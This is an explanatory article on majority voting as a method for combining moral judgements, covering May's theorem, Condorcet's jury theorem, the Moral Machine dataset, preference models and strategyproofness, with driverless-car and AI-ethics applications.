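# Majority voting as a way to combine moral preferences

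## What is a majority vote on a moral dilemma?

Majority voting on moral dilemmas turns many people's moral judgements into a single answer. Each person considers a dilemma, a moral choice between two options, and picks the option that seems morally better. The group's answer is the option that more people picked. The method comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from their members' votes, preferences or judgements. Ramon Llull proposed majority voting on pairs of options in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas de Condorcet worked out much of its mathematics in an essay of 1785. It was usually applied to elections and juries, but in the past ten years or so researchers have applied it to moral questions such as whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone.

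### Counting hands

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a driverless car whose brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

Suppose five people consider the case. Three raise their hands for staying on course and two for swerving, so the majority prefers that the car stay on course. To write this as a formula, code each answer for staying as +1 and each answer for swerving as −1. The five answers add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. The total is positive, which means the first option wins. For any number of people n, with vᵢ standing for the answer of person i:

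collective preference = sign(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

The sign is +1 when the sum is positive, −1 when it is negative, and 0 when the two sides tie.

*Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supplies the standard vocabulary. Each person's answer is a pairwise judgement, and the full list of answers is a profile. An aggregation rule is any function that takes a profile and returns a collective preference. Majority rule is one such function. If three people must each answer +1 or −1, there are eight possible profiles. A rule may assign any of three results to each profile, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible aggregation rules for a group of three. One of them always returns the second person's answer. Others give some people's votes more weight before adding them up.

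Majority rule ignores both the margin of a vote and the strength of the voters' preferences. The formula gives +1 for a vote of five to nil and for a vote of three to two, even if the three barely lean one way and the two are appalled. The rule also takes the two options as given. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of collective decision, in which each voter also reports which options are acceptable, and the group may accept all, some or none of them. A majority vote on the car cannot reject both outcomes, so someone who finds both intolerable can only abstain or pick one. Whether such forced answers should count is a separate dispute.

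### Moral preferences and self-interested ones

The count depends on which question voters think they are answering. A moral preference is a judgement about what should happen, while a self-interested preference is about what a person wants for themselves. An old way to tell them apart, from welfare economics, is to ask what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected.

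The same people can consider a driverless car's behavior moral and still be reluctant to buy the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, participants imagined themselves riding with another person, in some versions a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a relative was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Another 267 participants divided 100 points among different driving algorithms. The self-sacrificing algorithm received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice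 for other people's cars, but 33 as a choice for a car to buy themselves.

A majority could therefore vote one way on "which car is more moral?" and the other way on "which car would you buy?" without any voter changing their mind. The purchase figures are stated intentions about a product people could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues expected that attitudes might shift. But the distinction between the two questions does not depend on the exact figures, and to find a collective moral preference, voters must be asked about morality.

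### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such ballots comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a group based mainly at the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. Visitors saw drawings of two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The 20 possible characters included a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors could click a button to read a written description if the drawings were unclear.

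The dilemmas came in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 consisted of two each on gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans against pets) and the number of characters. The software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The stories left nothing uncertain, including whether a character was a child and whether those hit by the car would die.

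By the time of their 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Across the whole dataset, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for elderly ones, so people spared the young roughly three times in four when choosing between the two. The other strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

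These answers come from people who chose to visit a website. Among the 130 countries that the researchers compared, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. A head count over the whole sample would give the country with the most respondents more than four thousand times the weight of the country with the fewest, a gap that reflects internet traffic and has little to do with population. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive about what any society prefers.

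*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses the most important dataset for voting, which comes from the same website. It contains 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The website drew the twelve structured dilemmas in each session from about 26 million possibilities, so each possible dilemma received less than one answer on average. Almost no dilemma had answers from a large group of people. To find the majority preference in a given accident, researchers therefore have to estimate how people would have voted from their answers to other accidents.

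### Features, weights and chance

The usual way to model a person's preferences starts by describing each option as a list of numbers, called features. Each feature measures one aspect of the option, such as the number of people it spares. Noothigattu and colleagues use 23 features for each Moral Machine option: whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, whether it is crossing legally, a count for each of the 20 character types, and the total number of characters. A second list of the same length, called the weight vector, records how much the person values each feature. The option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

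The car with failed brakes is a small example with three features. The last column of the table shows the weight an invented voter gives each feature.

| Feature of the group spared | Stay on course | Swerve | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Number of children | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Crossing illegally (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Score | 2.1 | 1.3 | |

Staying on course scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.1. Swerving scores 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3, so the voter leans towards staying on course by 0.8.

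A voter with fixed scores would choose the same way every time, and real people do not. A random utility model allows for this by adding a random error to each score at the moment of choice. The person then picks whichever option comes out higher on that occasion. Two versions dominate the field, and they differ only in the shape of the error. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model the errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With the scale that Noothigattu and colleagues choose, the probability of picking option A over option B is

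P(A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. For the voter in the table this is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With the same weights, the second model gives 69%. Most of the gap comes from the models using different units, since multiplying the second model's weights by about 1.7 makes the two curves almost coincide.

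Both are binary choice models in which the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two scores. Features with the same value in both options therefore don't affect the choice, and if the difference is zero, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. In the table, both options spare three people, so the weight on the number of people has no effect, whether it is 0.5 or 50. If there were two more adults in the car, the weight would matter, because the difference would rise to 1.8 and the probability of staying on course would rise to 96% in the first model and 86% in the second.

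A computer estimates each person's weights from their answers by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. The Moral Machine data provide about 14 answers per person for estimating 23 weights. This leaves a lot of room for error, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that it may be too little data for accurate individual models. More answers would not remove another limit of this framework. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that models of this family reduce everything a person thinks about a dilemma to one score difference and treat hesitation as noise around it.

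### Three things to put to the vote

Once people have weight vectors as well as opinions on cases, the phrase "voting on moral questions" becomes ambiguous.

A majority vote on a moral dilemma is, most simply, a vote on a single case. Each person, or a model of that person, reports +1 or −1, and majority rule takes the sign of the sum.

Often, though, there are more than two options, and people then have to rank them. For example, a charity with a van full of food may have hundreds of organisations to choose from. There are many rules for combining these rankings. One is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. With two options, each voter gives one point to their favourite and none to the other, so the Borda count agrees with majority rule, but the two can disagree when there are three or more options.

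One can also combine the weight vectors themselves, before any particular case comes up. In their four-step system for automating ethical decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights of all 1.3 million people and use the result to decide each case. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what this averaging does to minorities.

Averaging weights can give a different answer from counting votes. Suppose two people's scores favour staying on course by 0.2 and 0.3, and a third person's scores favour swerving by 0.9. The majority prefers staying on course, but the averaged weights favour swerving because 0.9 is more than the other two scores combined. Majority voting counts only which option each person prefers, while averaging also counts by how much, so one person with large weights can outvote two with small ones. Whether that is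 a defect depends on what the size of a fitted weight means. A large weight may reflect strong conviction, but in a random utility model it may equally reflect consistent answering, since larger weights make a person's choices more predictable.

### Where people use such votes

The best-known proposed use is in driverless cars, though it has mostly not been put into practice. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should know about public preferences, but don't claim that they should always follow them. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong public preference for sparing the young.

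In kidney exchange, the matching of patients with compatible donors, Freedman and colleagues collected comparisons of eight simplified patient types from 289 online workers. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the resulting weights were used to break ties between plans that matched equally many patients. No vote took place, and the weights are easy to misread. If people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young patient's treatment is worth nine times as much. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview-based study of kidney allocation, still gives a reason to want group preferences, which is that a hospital system needs one policy that it applies uniformly. The study also found that people's individual reasoning varied so much that models of it were often inaccurate, and adding inaccurate models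 together does not represent anyone's preferences.

A food donation system that researchers worked on with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, came closer to actual voting. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons each, far more than the typical visitor to the Moral Machine.

Researchers far more routinely hold small majority votes to label datasets of moral judgements, which are then used to test language models. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) put each of 307 dilemmas to five participants and took the majority's choice as the human answer. They did this once with the two original options and once with two more, a compromise and a reframing of the problem. Five votes always produce a majority when there are two options, but with four they may split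 two, two and one. When participants had four options, they picked one of the added ones about 60% of the time, so a clear majority between two options may exist only because no other option was offered.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) used even smaller electorates in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Three annotators, from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, judged each of 500 short moral scenarios, and the majority label became the standard for comparing several language models. With three voters, one changed vote can reverse any split verdict. Machidon and colleagues therefore describe the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

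## Why majority rule when there are only two options?

A group of three people has 6,561 possible aggregation rules, most of them absurd. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only one that meets four modest-looking conditions, and that this holds for groups of any size. This result is the best-known argument for majority rule, but its weight in ethics depends on whether the conditions still seem modest when the vote is about whom to save.

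### May's theorem

In May's version, people can also be indifferent, and an indifferent vote counts as 0. In the table, f is an aggregation rule, and v and w are two profiles.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every possible profile has exactly one result | f(v) is a single value, −1, 0 or +1, for every v |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who cast which vote | f(w) = f(v) whenever w is a reordering of v |
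| Neutrality | If everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses | f(−v) = −f(v) |
| Positive responsiveness | If an option is winning or tied and someone moves towards it, it wins | If f(v) is 0 or +1, and w differs from v only in that wᵢ > vᵢ for one person i, then f(w) = +1 |

The last formula applies to the first option, and by neutrality it also applies to the second. May's theorem is that a rule for choosing between two options meets all four conditions if and only if it is majority rule.

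When three people all vote, there are 6,561 possible rules. Decisiveness removes none of them, because each already gives one result per profile. Under anonymity, only the number of +1 votes matters. That number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so 3⁴ = 81 rules remain. Neutrality makes the result for 0 such votes the reverse of the result for 3, and the result for 1 the reverse of the result for 2, which leaves 3² = 9 rules. Only one of the nine, majority rule, is positively responsive.

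*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a slide deck on May's paper, gives the general proof, which is not much longer. Anonymity means the result can depend only on how many people voted +1, 0 and −1.

Suppose the two sides are equal, say two votes each and one abstention, and the rule returns +1. If everyone reversed their vote, neutrality would require −1. But the reversed profile has the same counts, so anonymity would require +1. A decisive rule cannot return both. The same contradiction follows if the rule returns −1, so equal counts must produce a tie.

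Next, suppose the first option is ahead by one vote. If one of its supporters had abstained, the counts would have been equal and the result a tie. Restoring that vote moves one voter towards the first option, so by positive responsiveness the first option wins. If it is ahead by two, removing one supporter's vote leaves a lead of one, so the first option wins, and it still wins when the vote is restored. Repeating this step proves the result for every larger lead, and neutrality extends it to cases where the second option is ahead.

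The theorem also holds if nobody may abstain. Suppose a rule failed to choose the first option at three votes to two. By neutrality, that option would then tie or win at two to three. If one voter switched to it, it would have to win at three to two, which contradicts the assumption.

### Are the conditions reasonable for moral questions?

None of the four conditions follows from the other three. Hansen shows this with four rules that each break one condition and meet the other three, so a person can reject any one condition without giving up the others.

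A majority vote in which one person's vote counts twice breaks anonymity. People might want unequal votes on moral questions because some voters judge better than others, or because some have more at stake. A less obvious problem is that treating ballots equally, as anonymity requires, does not always treat people equally. The Moral Machine's respondents, for example, are spread very unevenly across countries. Reweighting their answers to match each country's population would break anonymity, even though it would be meant to give people a more equal say.

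Decisiveness rules out a coin toss, because the same votes could lead to staying on course today and swerving tomorrow. That seems right for a public policy on life and death, although some philosophers think a lottery is the fairest way to choose between two lives when nothing else separates them. Decisiveness also requires the rule to accept every profile, however vile the votes are. Anyone who thinks that rights limit what a majority may decide will object. The German commission that ruled out distinguishing between victims by age took that view, and settled the question regardless of what the public might have answered. Someone who agrees with the commission can still accept majority rule for other questions.

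A tie counts as a definite result, but a car with failed brakes cannot act on one. *A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) gives a version of the theorem in which no rule for an even number of voters can avoid ties and still be anonymous, neutral and responsive. When the vote splits evenly, staying on course by default violates neutrality, giving a chairperson the casting vote violates anonymity, and tossing a coin violates decisiveness. Ties are mostly a problem for small groups. Two people who vote at random tie half the time, and a hundred people tie about 8% of the time.

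Neutrality is the hardest condition to defend in ethics. Suppose the car swerves only if at least two-thirds of voters want it to. It then stays on course whether 60% favour swerving or 60% favour staying, so the rule is biased towards inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a bias may sometimes be justifiable, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and they may want a similar presumption against swerving.

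But this belief is already a reason to vote against swerving. People who hold it have taken it into account in their votes, so a threshold counts it twice and imposes it on voters who reject it. A threshold makes more sense when the reason for caution lies outside the voters' judgements, for example when an action is irreversible and the votes are unreliable. Even then, it only helps if the default is good. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, mentions a council that required a two-thirds vote in each of its three chambers, and then the agreement of all three. Rae calls this a fine protection against errors of doctrine, provided that the existing doctrine is entirely correct.

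Positive responsiveness combines a weak requirement with a strong one. The weak requirement is that a vote never harms the option it supports. Only perverse rules violate this, such as one that picks the option with fewer votes. The strong requirement is that a single vote must break any tie. Rules that declare a tie unless everyone agrees, or unless one option gets two-thirds of the votes, don't meet it.

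Manning states May's theorem with only the weak demand, and therefore needs to add that the rule should produce as few ties as possible. Without that addition, three of the 6,561 rules for three people meet the conditions: majority rule, the unanimity rule, and a rule that always declares a tie. So the strong demand effectively bans indecision. This suits dilemmas in which something will happen even if no one decides, as when a car stays on course while it waits for a consensus. The strong demand is less suitable when people could postpone the decision and keep talking. Rousseau, whom Rae quotes, thought that the required margin should shrink as a matter becomes more urgent, until a majority of one is enough.

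### Why honest voting is safe

With two options, a voter can be dishonest only by abstaining or by voting for the option they like less. Under majority rule, neither can help them, whatever the others do. Suppose the vote on the car stands at three to two for staying on course. If one of the two dissenters switches, staying wins by four to one. If one of the three switches, swerving wins, which that person did not want. A voting rule is called strategyproof if dishonesty never helps a voter.

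When there are more than two options, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose three people use the Borda count to rank four options: the original answers A and B, a compromise, and a reframing of the problem. A first place earns three points, a second two and a third one. The first person's honest ranking is A, compromise, reframing, B. The other two rank reframing first, then compromise, B and A. If everyone is honest, reframing wins with seven points and the compromise comes second with six. But if the first person reports compromise, A, B, reframing, the compromise, which they prefer to reframing, wins by seven points to six.

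The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem is not specific to the Borda count. They showed that any strategyproof rule for picking a single winner from people's rankings is a dictatorship if at least three options can win. In a dictatorship, one fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible winners. Manning explains that the theorem requires at least three possible winners because majority rule between two options is strategyproof without being a dictatorship. The theorem also doesn't apply to a ballot with ten options if the rule only ever chooses between the same two.

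Majority rule is strategyproof when there are two options, but so are weighted voting and two-thirds thresholds, because under all these rules a vote never harms the option it supports. Other kinds of manipulation are still possible. Whoever chooses the two options on the ballot can influence the result, and people who vote on several questions can trade votes.

Averaging people's weights, by contrast, rewards exaggeration. In the earlier example, staying on course lost with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 against 0.9 for swerving. If the first person had reported 0.8 instead of 0.2, staying on course would have won by 1.1 to 0.9.

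### Voting on many dilemmas at once

An automated system may face thousands of dilemmas, and people cannot vote on each one. Instead, each person could report a weight vector once, which would determine their vote in every case. But one false weight can change many votes at the same time, so people might gain by misreporting their weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that even then no one can gain by lying, provided that people's preferences have a certain form.

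The result covers rules that settle each dilemma separately. For each dilemma, a function f takes everyone's votes, +1 or −1, and returns a number between −1 and +1. The system chooses the first option with probability (1 + f)/2, so it always chooses the first option at +1 and the second at −1. The function must be monotone, meaning that changing a vote from −1 to +1 never lowers f. It must also return +1 if everyone votes +1, and −1 if everyone votes −1. Majority rule meets these requirements, and so do a two-thirds threshold and following one voter drawn at random. The system can use majority rule for some dilemmas and a threshold for others.

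Every such rule is strategyproof and unanimous (Theorem 2 in the paper). Unanimous here means that if everyone has the same weights, the system makes the choice they all prefer in every dilemma.

To see why, let d be the amount by which a person scores the first option above the second in a dilemma. Compared with a system that chooses at random, the rule gives this person a benefit of ½ × f × d, and their total benefit is the average of this over all the dilemmas the system meets. The person wants f to be as high as possible when d is positive and as low as possible when d is negative, so their best vote is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Reporting their true weight vector produces the best vote in every dilemma, so no false one can do better. Exaggerating also has no effect, since someone with score differences of 0.8 and −0.3 in two dilemmas votes +1 and −1, and would cast the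 same votes if all their weights were multiplied by ten.

The proof assumes that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features. This guarantees that some weight vector matches the person's own vote in every dilemma. Suppose a voter cares about the number of children in a group only if the group is crossing legally. One weight for children and another for crossing illegally cannot express this view. Any vector the voter reports will produce some votes they disagree with, and the one that seems most honest may not serve them best. Adding a feature for the number of children crossing legally would solve the problem, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a richer list of features can accommodate many such preferences. They also concede that if the features omit something people care about, the guarantee holds only for the approximation of their preferences.

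Adding up benefits this way also assumes that a person's view of one verdict does not depend on the others. But some voters care about the overall pattern. A voter might care most that the system treats passengers and pedestrians consistently, whichever group it favours. They could then have a reason to vote against their own view of one case to bring it into line with the rest.

### The chance of being on the winning side

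May's conditions concern the procedure and don't address how well people do under it. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor made an argument about that.

Rae imagines a committee member who has to choose a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. The rule sets k, the number of votes needed to adopt a proposal. The member is disappointed if the committee rejects a proposal they support or adopts one they oppose. Rae assumes that each member is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of the other members, and that every disappointment is equally bad. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority rule minimises the chance of disappointment under these assumptions. In a committee with an odd number of members, no other value of k does as well.

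In a committee of five, the number of the other four members who favour a proposal is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Under majority rule, a member who supports the proposal gets their way if at least two of the others also support it, which has a probability of (6 + 4 + 1)/16 = 11/16. A member who opposes it gets their way if at most two of the others support it, which also has a probability of 11/16. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

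| Votes needed | Chance of winning if in favour | Chance of winning if against | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 53% |
| 2 | 94% | 31% | 63% |
| 3 (majority) | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 31% | 94% | 63% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 6% | 100% | 53% |

With five voters, majority rule is best because it always leaves more winners than losers, while every other threshold sometimes leaves more losers than winners. The advantage shrinks as the group grows. With 101 members who vote at random, each member's chance of winning under majority rule is only about 54%.

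The table treats unwanted action and unwanted inaction as equally bad. Rae notes that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change. In a committee of five, if unwanted action is more than one and a half times as bad as unwanted inaction, requiring four votes is better than requiring three. If it is more than four times as bad, requiring unanimity is best. A bias towards inaction can therefore be expressed as a voting threshold. Someone who thinks that a wrongful swerve is twice as bad as a wrongful failure to swerve, for example, has a reason to want a threshold of four out of five.

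The assumption of independence fits moral disagreement badly, because moral views tend to cluster. People who hold the minority view on most questions will lose much more often than the table suggests. Members can also form a bloc on purpose. Rae calculates that if three of the five members settle each question by majority among themselves and then vote together, their chance of winning rises from 11/16 to 12/16, while the two outsiders' chance falls to 1/2. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) studied a broader set of cases in which people do not yet know which option they will prefer. In many of these cases, majority rule gives voters the highest expected benefit of any anonymous, strategyproof rule. But in some cases where preferences are correlated, another strategyproof rule gives everyone a higher expected benefit.

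It is also unclear whether moral voters want their side to win, as people voting on their own interests reasonably do. Someone voting on what a driverless car should do presumably wants the car to do the right thing, so they have a reason to hope they lose if their own judgement is mistaken.

### What May's theorem leaves out

None of May's four conditions concerns how strongly people feel, because the ballots don't record it. Suppose people could instead give any number from −10 to +10. Adding up the numbers would also be decisive, anonymous, neutral and positively responsive, but it could give a different result. If three people give +1 and two give −9, the total is −15 and the second option wins, although the majority prefers the first. May's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer majority rule to a rule that uses intensity, because it singles out majority rule only among rules for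 ballots that record only the direction of each person's preference.

The theorem also covers only a single decision between two fixed options. May suggested that a group could use its preferences between pairs to choose among more options. Hansen describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that a group might choose x over y, y over z and z over x, which doesn't determine what it should choose when all three are available. Arrow added that with more than two options, May's conditions no longer pick out a single rule. Choosing the option with the most first places and adding up the ranks both satisfy them.

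The four conditions also apply to each vote separately. If the same 60% of a population wins a hundred votes in a row, every result satisfies them all, even though the other 40% have lost every time.

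## Is the majority's moral verdict evidence of what is right?

Suppose 60 out of 101 people say that a car with failed brakes should stay on course. The 41 who disagree can treat this result as evidence about a moral fact and conclude that they are probably wrong. Or they can accept it as a fair settlement, because the car has to do something and everyone had an equal say, while still believing that the car should swerve. May's conditions are compatible with both interpretations, since they concern only how the result depends on the votes.

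### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for treating the majority's verdict as evidence of what is right rests on a theorem in Condorcet's essay of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version, in which an odd number of people vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each person votes correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

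With three voters and p = 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For n voters, the formula is

P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
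|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 51.5% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 10,001 | almost 100% | 98% | almost 0% |

To see why size matters, suppose two more people join the group. They can change who wins only if one side leads by a single vote. The result then changes if the wrong side leads and both newcomers are right, or if the right side leads and both are wrong. When p = 0.6, the first case is 1.5 times as likely as the second, so adding the pair makes the majority more likely to be right. When p = 0.4, the second case is 1.5 times as likely as the first, so each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right.

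If the majority's verdict is evidence of what is right, the margin matters too, although majority rule ignores it. Suppose that each option was equally likely to be correct before the vote, and that each voter has the same probability p of being right whichever option is correct. Then each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p = 0.6. A three-to-two vote makes the majority 60% likely to be right, the same as a single voter, and a five-to-zero vote makes it 88% likely. At 60 to 41 the probability is above 99.9%, so the 41 dissenters should be almost certain that they are wrong. Few people react this way to losing a moral vote, which suggests that they doubt at least one of the theorem's premises for moral questions.

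### Is there a fact to be right about?

A jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If "right" meant "chosen by the majority", the majority could never be wrong, but its verdict would not be evidence of anything else. Many people doubt that moral questions have correct answers that are independent of the vote.

According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premise that a moral question has a correct answer does not require moral facts that exist independently of human beings. A standard that a society has developed for itself is enough, as long as it was in place before the vote. The wording of the ballot also matters. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by the same two authors, compares two questions about British membership of the European Union. Asking voters whether they prefer to remain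 invites them to report a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country invites a judgement that could be mistaken. The Moral Machine asked what the car "should" do, and whether that question has a correct answer depends on what one thinks moral claims are about.

On one prominent view, moral facts consist of preferences. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Adler examines theories on which one thing is morally better than another because a community of "ideal advisors" would prefer it. The advisors are ordinary people imagined as fully rational, well informed and impartial. If such a theory is true, a real vote might be evidence of what the voters would prefer if they were like this.

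Adler also points out that advisors should have equal weight if their preferences constitute the moral facts, but not if their preferences are only evidence of facts that have some other basis, because some advisors may then have special expertise. The evidence reading therefore undermines May's anonymity condition, unless everyone judges equally well or nobody can tell who judges better.

### Are people right more often than not?

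Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to assume that people do better than a coin flip. People who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse all their judgements, and will then usually be right. But they have to discover this first. Someone who is bad at guessing weights can check the guesses on a scale, but moral questions have no such check. We can test voters only on dilemmas whose answers we already accept, and we don't need a vote to settle those.

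Seth Baum makes a related objection in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The claim that crowds give better moral answers requires a standard of "better". That standard has to come from an ethical view chosen in advance, because using the crowd's own view would make the argument circular. People who turn to voting usually hope to avoid choosing such a view. A defender can answer that the theorem requires only that a correct answer exists, not that anyone knows it. This is true, but it gives no reason to believe that p is above one half.

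Competence also differs between people. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and forms a committee with two people who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the first person would do better alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the most reliable rule for independent voters of unequal competence is generally a weighted vote. The standard formula gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. Under this formula, the person who is right 90% of the time should outvote five people who are each right 60% of the time.

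The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but still rejects rule by the competent. In Estlund's view, those excluded deserve a justification, and nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt. This argument is especially strong in ethics, where people who disagree about a dilemma will often also disagree about who judges dilemmas well.

Estlund also objects that voters' competence can depend on how the options are described. Suppose a food charity asks whether a delivery should go to one particular shelter or to any of several hundred other places. Any single shelter is unlikely to be the best choice, so voters may reject it even when it is the best, and in those cases their competence is below one half. The problem is much smaller when the two options are equally specific, such as staying on course and swerving.

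### Shared culture and shared prejudice

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it does not make their votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. People who grew up with the same language, religion and stories tend to be right and wrong about the same things.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and co-authors hoped that combining many people's moral views might produce a better system than any one person's. They reasoned, in a line that Noothigattu and colleagues quote, that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". Idiosyncratic mistakes do tend to cancel, as when one voter is too fond of athletes and another too fond of doctors. But if most voters think that a homeless person's life matters less than other lives, a count of a million votes would reproduce that prejudice more reliably than a single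 vote drawn at random, even if everyone voted alone and in secret.

Conitzer's slides for a 2023 talk, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, also list the objection that a system that learns from people will at best match current human morality, along with the reply that individuals' errors are voted out. They quote an earlier paper in which Conitzer and colleagues describe how to remove "bias, prejudice, and confusion" from people's judgements as an unsolved problem.

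Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that no simple repair of the theorem works because its two premises, that votes are independent and that voters are competent, are each plausible alone but almost never together. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything the voters share, including their culture and the facts in front of them. But then we can no longer assume that the voters are competent, because on some questions those shared influences mislead them.

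Their own version of the theorem assumes only that favourable conditions are at least as common as unfavourable ones, meaning that competence is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but even very large groups can be wrong. Suppose a culture is a good guide on three-quarters of moral questions, where each person is right with probability 0.7, and a bad guide on the rest, where the probability is 0.3. Each person is right 60% of the time overall, as before. Three voters are right 64.2% of the time, and 101 voters are right 75% of the time. Adding a million more voters would barely help, because the majority is already right on nearly all the questions where the culture is a good guide and wrong on nearly all the others, where a voter picked at random would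 be right 30% of the time.

Shared influences may matter more in moral dilemmas than in criminal trials. Jurors can notice different things about a witness, and a vote pools what they noticed. Visitors to the Moral Machine were told all the facts of each case, so they had no separate observations to pool. Their judgments could still differ because of slips of attention, which do cancel out, and differences in moral outlook. An electorate from many cultures would help if the cultures make different mistakes. Discussion before the vote could help too. It threatens independence in Condorcet's version of the jury theorem, but in Dietrich and Spiekermann's it is useful whenever it makes people better judges. Discussion can also be used to mislead voters, and a campaign that reaches all of them is another shared influence. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI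 Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people may manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them.

### Voting as a fair way to act together

The fairness reading does not need any of these premises. It starts from the fact that people who disagree must sometimes act on one policy. If one person's view prevailed because it was theirs, everyone else's judgement would count for less, even though they too had thought about the question and would have to live with the answer. An equal vote treats them all as people whose judgement matters. The losers only have to concede that they were not entitled to a larger say than anyone else, and can still believe that they were right.

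Seth Baum calls this the procedural justification and finds it in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI's programmers have no automatic claim to a bigger vote than others on its design. Some philosophers go further than Estlund and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, think it would be unfair to exclude people from democratic decisions even if their incompetence were beyond reasonable doubt.

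However, equal respect alone does not justify majority rule, because a coin toss also treats everyone alike. The argument also needs the claim that respecting people's judgement means letting it affect the result. That claim supports something like May's positive responsiveness.

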